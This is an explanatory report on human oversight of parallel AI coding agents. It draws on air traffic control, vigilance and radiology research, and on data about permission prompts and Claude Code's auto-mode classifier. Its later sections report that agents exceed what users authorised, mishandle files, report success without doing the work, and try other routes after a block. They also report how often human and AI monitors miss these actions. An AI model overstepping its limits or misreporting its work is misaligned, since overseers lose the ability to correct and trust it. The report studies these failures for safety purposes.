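Computers use flight plans and past traffic to forecast how many aircraft each sector will contain. The FAA recommends that traffic managers look 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead. They see a yellow or red warning if a sector is forecast to approach or exceed its limit. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) explains that a brief peak can set off an alert, because one minute over the limit marked a whole 15-minute period. The FAA's 2014 order therefore advised managers to restrict traffic mainly when the excess would last more than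 about five minutes, and to act about an hour beforehand.

When traffic would exceed a sector's limit, managers decide how to handle it. According to Hanson and colleagues, they typically allow the excess for a short time, assign another controller or split the sector. If that isn't enough, they can increase the spacing between arriving aircraft, reroute some, hold them in the air or delay their departure.

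Controllers routinely combine sectors when traffic is light and split them as it grows. According to the FAA's expert in the ICAO answers, the controller splitting a sector briefs a colleague on the traffic, moves the colleague's share of the aircraft to a new radio frequency and transfers responsibility for them. The FAA plans its shifts around normal peaks so that it has enough controllers for every sector that usually needs one.

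In January 2025, the FAA permanently split a busy sector over the Gulf coast in two at about 37,000 feet. The old sector had a limit of 21 aircraft, and the new ones have limits of 20 and 21. This nearly doubled the capacity, but using all of it takes a second controller position.

Splitting sectors further brings smaller gains. Welch and colleagues note that a small sector at full load needs about as many controllers as a large one but handles fewer aircraft. Aircraft also cross more boundaries, and each crossing involves a handover.

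None of these measures requires the controller to spend less time looking at each aircraft. Controllers, supervisors and traffic managers share responsibility for the load, so an overloaded controller doesn't have to be the one who notices the problem. The current FAA order also requires centres to keep a record of each red alert for 45 days. If the same sector keeps overloading at the same time of day, the centre has to investigate and may recommend redesigning the sector.

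### Driverless cars and drones

Remote staff also support driverless taxis, but they handle exceptions instead of following every journey. Waymo's *Advice not control* (2026) reports that the company, which runs robotaxis in several US cities, had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

With 70 people on duty for 3,000 cars, there are about 43 cars for each person, but the 3,000 include cars that are parked or charging. Waymo's weekly total of more than 400,000 rides gives a clearer idea of the work. If 70 people are on duty around the clock, each covers about 34 rides an hour. Their workload depends on how often the cars send requests for help and how long each request takes to answer.

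In February 2026, US Senator Ed Markey asked seven driverless vehicle companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, how often humans intervene (Senator Markey's office, 2026). The companies would not disclose this, according to *Robotaxi companies won't say how often remote operators intervene* (Hawkins, 2026). Without that figure, a ratio of staff to cars can't show whether the staff have time to look properly at each request.

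At Waymo, the car usually initiates contact with remote staff. According to the company's account in *Google's Waymo tells Congress it has never used remote driving*, the driving system requests guidance when a situation is ambiguous, receives an answer within seconds and makes the final decision. Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reports that the car can reject a suggestion. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said its remote staff may take control of the car.

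Letting the car decide when to request help saves staff a great deal of attention, but they see mainly the situations it flags as doubtful. If the car misjudges a situation with high confidence, it won't request help. The roboticist Philip Koopman, a critic of the industry, argues in *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026) that the car and its remote assistant should be judged on whether they are acceptably safe together.

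A car that needs help may already be blocking traffic. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) describes Waymo's procedure for one such case. If a car has stopped in a traffic lane, some US staff can prompt it to move forward at 2 miles an hour until it is out of the way. Waymo told Senator Markey that staff had done this only in training.

A large group of assistants can answer quickly even when they are busy. In the simplest queueing model, if one person is busy 80% of the time, four out of five requests have to wait. If 70 people are equally busy and any of them can answer any car, only about one request in twenty has to wait. The calculation assumes that requests arrive independently, but a power cut that put a city's traffic lights out could make hundreds of cars request help at once.

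Some regulators have set a fixed ratio of operators to vehicles. China long required about one remote operator for every three vehicles on the road, according to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), but has since loosened the rule. Such a rule is easy to enforce, but it has the same weakness as counting aircraft, because it treats a car that needs help every ten minutes the same as one that needs it once a week.

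In March 2026, US Senator Markey's office (2026) published a report on his investigation, describing a "patchwork of safety practices" across the industry. Markey urged federal safety officials to investigate the companies, as Axios reported in *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

Developers of delivery drones are planning for several pilots to share a fleet. *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios* (Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson) used data from a NASA simulation in which each pilot supervised 12 drones and had to reroute two or four at a time around a temporary no-fly zone. The researchers hope to detect when a pilot is becoming overloaded and suggest passing some drones to a colleague. Like splitting a sector, this would need a colleague with time to spare.

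### What carries over to AI agents

The most useful idea to borrow is probably to budget the supervisor's time instead of counting agents. A supervisor could record how much of their time each session takes, including giving instructions, answering questions, checking work and catching up. If each session takes 10 minutes of that time per hour, six would fill the hour, but a 42-minute budget allows only four.

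Air traffic control also shows the value of limiting work before it arrives. A developer who already has too much to check can put off starting a task, much as a traffic manager keeps an aircraft on the ground. Delaying a task is easier than delaying a flight because there are no passengers waiting. But a developer working alone has to do the jobs of both controller and traffic manager, and may be too absorbed in the current sessions to notice that there are too many.

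Busy periods are harder to forecast with agents than with aircraft. Aircraft file flight plans and mostly follow known routes, so managers can predict a busy period an hour or two ahead. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko found that agents' own forecasts of how long they will run are often far off.

Controllers also have exact rules for keeping aircraft apart. With radar, the usual minimum is 5 nautical miles horizontally, or 1,000 feet vertically for most cruising altitudes. A computer can measure both and warn of a conflict. Code changes have no equivalent minimum distance, and two changes can clash even when they are in different files.

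Both fields also restrict who can do the work. Controllers need a licence or certificate, and Waymo's remote staff must have driving licences and pass background checks and drug tests. Most capacity models for air traffic control are based on a controller of average skill, and the supervisor adjusts for who is on duty that day. In contrast, anyone with an account can open eight AI agent sessions, even if they can't judge the results.

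An agent is also harder to hand to someone else than an aircraft or a driverless car. A controller can brief a colleague quickly because both know the airspace and the rules and can see the aircraft on the screen. A Waymo assistant can probably deal with a blocked road without knowing much about the earlier part of the ride. But a developer who takes over a colleague's session has to find out what the colleague wanted, which the colleague may not have written down.

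Many failures in traffic are visible. An aircraft at the wrong altitude shows up on radar, and a car that can't proceed often stops, whereas an AI agent may report success when it hasn't done the work. Controllers also stop being responsible for an aircraft when it leaves their sector, but an agent's supervisor still has to check the result after the agent finishes.

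## How does the quality of decisions change under time pressure and high volume?

People usually make more mistakes when they decide faster, which psychologists call the speed–accuracy trade-off. A reviewer gathers evidence while reading and stops sooner when rushed.

Much of the research comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a suitcase. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes two thresholds that people set in such tasks: how long they look before deciding there is nothing to find (the quitting threshold), and how much evidence they need before calling something a target (the identification threshold). A supervisor with a long queue may stop looking for errors sooner, and may also want stronger evidence before sending work back, because every rejection creates another review.

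### Two ways to miss the same fault

Signal detection theory separates how well reviewers can judge from how willing they are to object. Sensitivity is how well a reviewer can tell bad work from good. The criterion is how strong the evidence must be before the reviewer raises an alarm. Researchers calculate both from the share of bad items a person catches (the hit rate) and the share of good items they wrongly flag (the false-alarm rate):

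sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 93% becomes 1.48 and 1% becomes −2.33. A reviewer who catches 93% of bad changes and wrongly flags 1% of good ones has a sensitivity of about 3.8.

Suppose agents submit 1,000 changes, of which 10 are harmful. The table compares that reviewer, who misses 7% of harmful changes, with two others who miss 30%. One of the two has the same sensitivity but a stricter criterion, and the other has the same criterion but lower sensitivity.

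| Reviewer | Harmful changes approved | Harmless changes held up | Share of all changes approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0.7 | 10 | 98% |
| Reluctant to object | 3 | Fewer than 1 | 99% |
| Less able to tell | 3 | 84 | 91% |

The reluctant reviewer lets through more than four times as many harmful changes as the careful one, but the approval rate is only about one percentage point higher. A manager who watches the approval rate and the length of the queue would probably think things were going well. The less able reviewer is easier to spot, because the developers of 84 harmless changes will complain.

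These two reviewers need different help. The one who can't tell good changes from bad could benefit from more time, a rest or a clearer explanation of each change. The reluctant one can tell, but needs to be encouraged to object on weaker evidence, perhaps by making it easier to send a change back. Encouraging the less able reviewer to object more would catch more harmful changes, but it would also hold up more than 84 harmless ones.

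### Long watches

During the Second World War, radar operators began to miss aircraft and submarines after 30 to 45 minutes on duty. This led the psychologist Norman Mackworth to test Royal Air Force observers, who watched a clock hand for two hours and reported whenever it jumped two steps instead of one. After half an hour, they caught fewer of the double jumps (recounted in Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer*).

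This decline became known as the vigilance decrement. According to *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), Mackworth found that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers have disagreed since the 1960s about whether people's sensitivity falls during a long watch or their criterion becomes stricter. A 1977 review by John Swets, who helped develop signal detection theory, found that people consistently became more reluctant to report a target, while their sensitivity often held up. In 1995, however, See and colleagues combined 138 experimental conditions and found that sensitivity fell in most of them. The average effect was fairly large, at 0.71 on a standardised scale.

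Thomson and colleagues later argued that such falls in sensitivity could result from the way it is calculated. People in these experiments raise so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall further. When they become more reluctant to respond, only their hits fall, which lowers the calculated sensitivity even if they can still detect signals equally well.

To test the idea, Thomson and colleagues had people watch for words that named four-legged animals. One group also saw occasional names of other animals, which were easier to mistake for targets. Comparing responses to the targets and these lures showed that the criterion had become stricter but sensitivity had not fallen. Other researchers have disputed the argument, and Klein and Feltmate think that ruling out lost sensitivity in all long watches goes too far. They add that people sometimes stop paying attention for a while, and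 that measures of sensitivity and criterion can't distinguish these lapses from the other explanations.

Feedback can help with both problems. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* reports an 18-minute experiment in which sensitivity fell by 1.09 standard deviations without feedback and by 0.40 with it. People who received feedback also became less reluctant to respond than those who didn't.

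A developer watching several agents' output scroll past is in a similar position to Mackworth's observers, because a machine controls the pace. But people reviewing finished work can slow down or take a break when they like, and the best evidence on that kind of work is more encouraging.

Taylor-Phillips and colleagues followed 360 specialists in England as they checked breast scans from 1,069,566 women. The specialists worked at their own pace and chose their own breaks. At the start of a session they took an average of 74 seconds per woman and called back 4.66% for further tests. By the 200th woman they took 55 seconds and called back 3.24%. The share of cancers they found didn't measurably change, so they raised fewer false alarms.

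Two specialists checked each woman's scans, and in part of the study they worked through the batch in opposite orders. Both became quicker and called back fewer women as they went on, so the change wasn't due to the difficult cases coming first.

The researchers suggest that, as a session went on, the specialists required stronger signs of disease before calling a woman back. At first they called back many women with only faint signs, so they could raise this threshold considerably without missing more cancers. In a similar Norwegian programme, false alarms fell by 19% over the first 100 cases, but cancers found also fell by about 5%. A code reviewer who rarely objects to anything may have less room to raise their threshold for objecting safely.

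### Rare faults

In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. The table uses these two miss rates for the careful and reluctant reviewers.

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people often saw the target, but only after they had pressed the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for tools among other objects in 1,400 pictures. Half of the participants could press a key to correct their previous answer.

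| Pictures containing a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

When participants could correct their answers, the three miss rates no longer differed to a statistically significant degree. An undo button would therefore help with slips of this kind, but it would help much less when a supervisor has read a change too quickly to see the fault. Fleck and Mitroff's participants answered in under 3 seconds on average, and the researchers doubted that such slips explain the errors of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on a scan.

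Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people's criterion for reporting one became much stricter, by 1.8 standard deviations on average, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets showed no reliable change. The true shift in criterion may be smaller, because smaller studies tended to report the largest effects and more than half of the eligible results lacked usable data.

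The shift was larger when people learned after every picture whether they had been right, perhaps because nearly every message confirmed that there had been nothing to find. A supervisor whose approved changes keep working gets similar confirmation, although it usually comes later and may have less effect. The benefit of feedback during long watches was found by following the same people over time, while this shift was found by comparing rare targets with common ones, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

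Mind wandering may also cause people to miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* and concluded that it was the main reason for their misses. Such misses would call for breaks or more varied work, since lowering the threshold for reporting a target doesn't help someone who isn't paying attention.

Experienced professionals also miss rare targets. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 scans with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. About 1% of the scans the radiologists read then had cancer, and they missed 30% of the planted cancers. Six of them later read the same 100 scans in a laboratory, where half showed cancer, and missed 12%. The laboratory differed from the clinic in other ways.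 But Evans and colleagues doubted that motivation explained the result, because radiologists should try harder when they think the patient is real.

Not every study has found the effect. In *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, people, including novices, missed no more lesions when lesions were rare. The task may have been too easy to reveal it, as people made relatively few errors. A 2003 laboratory study of radiologists also found no significant change in accuracy. However, when the researchers reanalysed their data, they found that the radiologists' confidence ratings had shifted in the direction a stricter criterion would predict.

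A particular kind of fault can be very rare even when faults in general are not. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes players in a game who had to spot 78 kinds of illegal item. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A developer who often finds small bugs in agents' code may still be poor at spotting a leaked password, because they may never have seen an agent leak one.

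Making people slow down has done little to solve the problem. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several attempts that failed, including making people wait before they could answer and using an eye tracker to show them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at. Having two people search has given mixed results.

A more successful method is to plant known targets in the work. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues asked 102 students to look for a T among Ls in 250 pictures, a tenth of which contained one. The students found more Ts when the researchers added 50 practice pictures, many or all of which contained a T, and told them afterwards whether they had been right. Later experiments suggested that this works because people come to expect more targets, and that it mainly helps them find targets that resemble the planted ones.

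Planting also has drawbacks. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, an earlier version that used bursts of frequent targets also raised false alarms. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, planted cases did no better than having two people read each scan. To plant faults in agents' work, someone would have to keep inventing faults that resemble the next real one.

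### Accepting what the machine proposes

In most experiments on rare targets, people look at a picture and get no advice. An agent's supervisor usually also reads in a summary that the work is finished and the tests pass. This creates a risk of automation bias, in which people follow an automated system's bad advice or overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices, and teams as well as individuals, and that training and instructions did not prevent it. They also found that people monitor automation less carefully when other tasks compete for their attention, as they normally do for someone running several agents.

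Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. People are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its decision before forming their own. Experienced developers have treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do, and have assumed that code is correct if it passes its tests. Repeated permission prompts can also lead people to approve actions without paying much attention. The paper bases its argument on other people's studies and doesn't measure how often supervisors miss errors.

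In signal detection terms, automation bias can work in two ways. A supervisor who reads the code may apply a stricter criterion, wanting unusually strong evidence before contradicting an agent that sounds confident. A supervisor who reads only the summary has lower sensitivity because they have less evidence to judge by. Writing down what a correct result should look like before opening the summary might help the first supervisor, but the second has to read the code to get the missing evidence.

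### Reviewers at work

There are few measured error rates for people reviewing agents' code, so the closest comparisons come from radiology, where colleagues often check each other's reports. *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate* (Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues, 2024) examined 643 errors by specialists at an American hospital between 2014 and 2020.

| Scans read in the shift | Errors found per 1,000 scans |
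|---|---|
| 19 or fewer | 1.34 |
| 20 to 28 | 1.88 |
| 29 or more | 2.60 |
| 67 to 90 | 3.03 |

The last row is a subset of the row above it. At these error rates, a specialist who reads 80 scans in a shift instead of 19 does about four times as much work and makes more than nine times as many errors. The paper describes the rate for 67 to 90 scans as 226% higher than the lowest rate, but it is 2.26 times the lowest rate, or 126% higher.

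Ivanovic and colleagues recommend a limit of 19 to 26 scans per shift. Their data can't show that volume alone caused the errors, because the researchers didn't account for shift length or scan complexity. Reviewers also found only a fraction of the errors. The error rate fell to 2.07 in shifts of 91 or more scans, but there were too few such shifts to conclude that very busy shifts are safer.

In a small pilot experiment, five radiologists read abdominal scans at their normal speed and at a faster one. They made major misses in 6 of 60 cases at normal speed and 16 of 60 at the faster speed. Four of the five did worse at the faster speed.

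Other findings suggest that speed is only one of several causes of error. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* (2020) describes a two-year study at a London hospital in which reporting speed seemed to matter less than other human and technical factors. *Challenges of after-hours pediatric imaging* cites research in which radiologists' errors peaked 10 to 12 hours into a shift.

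But working at night doesn't always lead to more errors. In *Reflections on training and management of junior radiologists*, senior staff corrected emergency reports no more often at night than during the day. The radiologists wrote about 20 reports an hour at night and 26 during the day, and the hospital gave them long rests around night shifts. It is hard to tell how much the slower pace and the rests each helped.

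*The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) studied developers who reviewed their own programs. Reviews at 200 lines an hour or less found more than half of the defects, and faster reviews found a smaller share, even after the researchers controlled for developers' ability. The reading speed that Long and colleagues cite, 20 to 40 lines a minute, is six to twelve times as fast as 200 lines an hour. At 200 lines an hour, reviewing the 2,800 lines that an agent could write in 20 minutes would take 14 hours.

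The limit of 200 lines an hour is not universal, because a careful reviewer of another person's code might need more time or less. Still, reading every line at ordinary reading speed is a weak guarantee. Quotas raise the same problem in other jobs. Some insurance doctors have signed off claims in seconds, and a count of completed claims can't show how many of those decisions were wrong.

### Why better agents can be harder to check

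When agents improve, reviewers see fewer faults and may become worse at finding them. Fleck and Mitroff's results without corrections give a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose 10% of 1,000 changes are harmful, and the reviewer misses 19% of those. A better agent then makes only 2% of changes harmful, and the reviewer misses 31%:

Before: 1,000 × 0.10 × 0.19 = 19 harmful changes approved

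After: 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.31 = 6.2 harmful changes approved

The better agent is still worth having, but harmful approvals fall by only about two thirds, while harmful changes fall by four fifths. If the developer responds by running three times as many agents, harmful approvals return to about 19, assuming the reviewer spends as long on each change as before. If the reviewer has no extra time, each change gets a third of the attention, and the miss rate would probably rise further.

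These miss rates come from students looking for pictures of tools, so they are not a sound basis for forecasting errors in code review. Using them that way would also mean assuming that faults will stay as easy to see as they are now, which is unlikely. As agents get better at running and fixing their own code, fewer of their mistakes will cause a crash or fail a test, and the remaining ones are more likely to look reasonable. For example, a program might calculate a refund correctly but send it to the wrong account.

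Rarer faults mainly make reviewers more reluctant to object, while more plausible faults make good and bad changes harder to tell apart. A reviewer of a better agent may therefore need both a reminder that faults still occur and more time to look for them, though the agent's good record makes it tempting to provide neither. Mitchell and colleagues connect this to what Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983, which is that the more work a system handles alone, the less practice people get at the skills they need when it fails.

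## Do people still check what an agent asks permission to do?

In Claude Code's Manual mode, users get a permission prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*. They can also switch off nearly all the prompts, or write rules that allow or block certain commands.

The more agent sessions someone runs, the more approval prompts they get. If each agent stops for approval 15 times an hour, someone running four sessions gets one prompt a minute, and consecutive prompts may concern different tasks. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and one felt that agents stopped saving time when "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

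*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let actions run without approval, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files, so even a careful reader couldn't have judged whether to approve it. People rarely report sessions in which nothing went wrong, so these counts don't show how often agents mishandle files.

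### What the approval rate can show

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts switched off. At some point, 62% of users have switched them off or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands.

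Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click by reflex, but the rate alone doesn't show whether they read the prompts. If one command in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who read every prompt and refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9%.

The rejected plans are better evidence, because they show that users do push back on some requests. But a plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the whole task in ordinary language. Users also normally ask for changes by rejecting the plan, so a rejection may have nothing to do with danger.

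In a survey of 107 practitioners by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default. A third had become less careful over time. Most also said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges. This is a sensible way to save attention, as long as people can recognize dangerous requests at a glance.

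People may not notice when they stop checking. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, and some said they approved commands without examining them. One said they might not realise they were doing this when very busy. In a later experiment, 36 participants were often confident in an agent's code while missing defects that caused no visible failure.

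### One dangerous command

Anthropic tested directly whether people notice a dangerous request. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor to do coding work in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what behaviour the study was measuring. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only the text changed, so approving it had no harmful effect.

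Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, in which a second AI model checks the agent's actions in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 937 of them, or 89%, and did equally well in long sessions.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
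| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Using both safeguards would have stopped only six more commands than auto mode alone. Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% through.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers worked in unfamiliar code and had nothing of their own at stake, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully. But the testers also knew they were being evaluated, which could have made them more careful than usual.

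Most real permission prompts are harmless, so a person who approves everything is nearly always right. The 13.6% figure covers only the rare harmful ones, which many users may seldom see, so it doesn't mean that people get 86% of all their decisions wrong.

The fall from 17% to 5% fits the earlier research on vigilance and rare targets, but it may have another cause. The testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest, and so were less careful from the start. If the number of prompts does cause the fall, parallel work makes the problem worse. At 15 prompts an hour per session, a person reaches 50 prompts in 3 hours and 20 minutes with one session, but in 50 minutes with four.

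The experiment also measured only how many dangerous commands each side stopped, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that an earlier version of its check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried to go beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to.

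Evidence from real use also favours auto mode, though less clearly. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users could choose their mode, and some probably kept manual approval for their riskiest work.

### Tests by other researchers

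Two independent experiments made requests easier to check, and people caught more of the bad ones. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers judged requests from agents that handled email, documents and purchasing. Half of the requests broke limits the user had set, and volunteers shown an ordinary permission prompt approved 55% of those.

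Some of these requests looked harmless on their own. In one example, an agent asks to send a report to an approved auditor, but several steps earlier it had filled the report with raw invoice data that the user wanted to keep private. A second group saw a prompt that restated the user's limits and explained what the earlier steps and the new action would do together, and they approved 24% of the unsafe requests. A third group saw the same facts in a chronological log and approved 32.5%, but the difference between these two groups could be due to chance. Most of the improvement therefore seems to come from giving people the missing facts.

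Reading those facts takes time. The median decision took 16 seconds with the ordinary prompt and 33 seconds with the fuller one. At 60 prompts an hour, a person would spend about 16 minutes of every hour on decisions with the ordinary prompt and 33 with the fuller one.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested 113 people who worked outside software. They supervised a simulated personal assistant through 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. People who reviewed each action individually blocked about 60% of those seven.

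In a second group, an automatic check allowed eight of the harmless actions and left the other ten for the person to decide. This group blocked about 54% of the overreaching actions, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made people more careful. A third group set rules in advance and blocked only about 40%. They mostly chose the rule "ask" and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. Some approvals may have been reasonable. In the first group, 30 of 34 people let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight.

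| What people were doing | Bad requests | Share of bad requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Coding, with prompts along the way | 1 per session | 14% |
| Judging requests, with an ordinary prompt | 6 of 12 | 45% |
| Supervising an assistant, approving every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |

In the two independent experiments, bad requests were common and judging them was the main job. A developer with four sessions is more like Anthropic's testers, because they have other work to do and rarely see a bad request. But that developer also knows the project and would suffer from a mistake. The true catch rate is probably between these results, and it may differ greatly between a personal experiment and a company's live systems.

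### When people stop approving each action

People who turn off prompts may still supervise by watching the agent and stepping in. Anthropic's February 2026 study of Claude Code, from when Manual mode was still the default, found signs of this. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let every action run without approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (single stretches of work) compared with 5% for new users.

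Anthropic thinks experienced users have moved from approving every step to watching for exceptions. The same numbers could also indicate neglect. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* noted that in more than 90% of turns, even experienced users don't intervene. Many interruptions also have little to do with catching mistakes. In 17% of them, Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone.

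Interruptions may also have increased because people had switched off the permission prompts, so they could no longer stop the agent by refusing an action and had to interrupt it instead. Anthropic suggests that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. And people who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

Data on the same users over time would show whether they change how they supervise agents. Researchers would also need to know how many harmful actions users stopped in time, how many they noticed only afterwards and how many they never noticed. For parallel work, it would be most useful to compare these figures by the number of sessions open. If users are watching for exceptions successfully, they should stop roughly the same share of harmful actions with four sessions as with one. If they are neglecting the agents, that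 share should fall as they add sessions.

### What replaced the prompts

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on its personal and team plans, except for users who had already chosen another mode. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*. Sessions run from scripts and those set up to meet US health-privacy rules still start in Manual mode.

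Cursor has made a similar check the default for new users of its code editor. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that the check blocks around 4% of the actions it reviews. The agent interrupts the user at all in only about 7% of chats, because it can often find a safer way to continue after a block.

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) criticises commercial agents because the only alternative to constant prompts is often an automatic reviewer that users may have little or no control over.

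Claude Code's auto mode applies the user's own rules first, except for very broad permissions, which it ignores. Claude can read files and edit most project files without a check, and the second AI model reviews most other actions. If it blocks one, Claude usually tries another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission.

In auto mode, Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. That lets one person keep more sessions running. But auto mode also encourages Claude to work without asking clarifying questions, so the supervisor may have fewer chances to correct a misunderstanding early.

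Users still approve a plan if they ask Claude to make one first, and they can require a permission prompt before particular commands, such as those that publish code. They can also state limits in conversation, such as "don't push". Anthropic warns that Claude Code may lose such a limit when it shortens a long conversation, and recommends a written rule for anything that must never happen. It also tells users not to replace review with auto mode for sensitive operations.

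An independent test shows that permission checks depend heavily on stating those limits. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested three coding agents on tasks such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The automatic checks wrongly approved 54% of out-of-scope actions in Claude Code, 80% in Qwen Code and 93% in Codex. In one task, the user asked an agent to delete old experiment files, and the check let it delete another person's files.

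The main reason was that nobody had told the agent or the check what was off limits. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke limits that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checks missed between 67% and 92% of these 132 actions, depending on the product. When Yang and colleagues added the limits to the requests, the checks missed between 8% and 26% of them. When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, none attempted an out-of-scope action.

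The researchers took the limits from the test's answer key, so the limits were more complete than those a busy developer would write. Even so, stating limits once per task may be a better use of a supervisor's attention than reading every permission prompt. A developer with four sessions would write four sets of limits instead of reading 60 prompts an hour.

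## Does human review of finished work become the bottleneck, or does it thin out?

When an automatic check handles most permission prompts, the supervisor's main remaining chance to catch a mistake is reviewing the finished work, which in software usually means reviewing a pull request. The reviewer is often a colleague of the person who started the agent, so a developer who runs several agents can fill other people's review queues as well as their own.

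*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that some developers see human review as the bottleneck that keeps companies from getting the full benefit of AI, while others want people to stay accountable at every step. At the company with the most detailed records so far, review became both slower and thinner during the same period.

### A company that set out to double its output

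*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, by Hao He and colleagues, follows a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software. In June 2025, its chief technology officer told the engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. Productivity meant the number of pull requests each engineer merged into the main code per month. The study uses records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

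The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, then removed the change among coworkers whose AI use had stayed the same over those months. For example, if a developer goes from 20 pull requests a month to 28, a rise of 40%, while those coworkers' output rises by 10%, the estimated gain from AI is about 27% (1.4 / 1.1 = 1.27). Developers started using AI at different times, which helps separate the effect of starting from anything that happened to everyone at once.

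Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI. Output was higher among developers who had used AI more, and by April 2026 the estimated gain had reached about 1.5 times the earlier level. The rest of the doubling occurred across all developers at the same time, so this method can't show whether AI caused it. Developers also chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and the most eager may have been speeding up anyway.

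The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so they didn't reach the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Reviewers had more to read in each pull request.

### Where the extra work went

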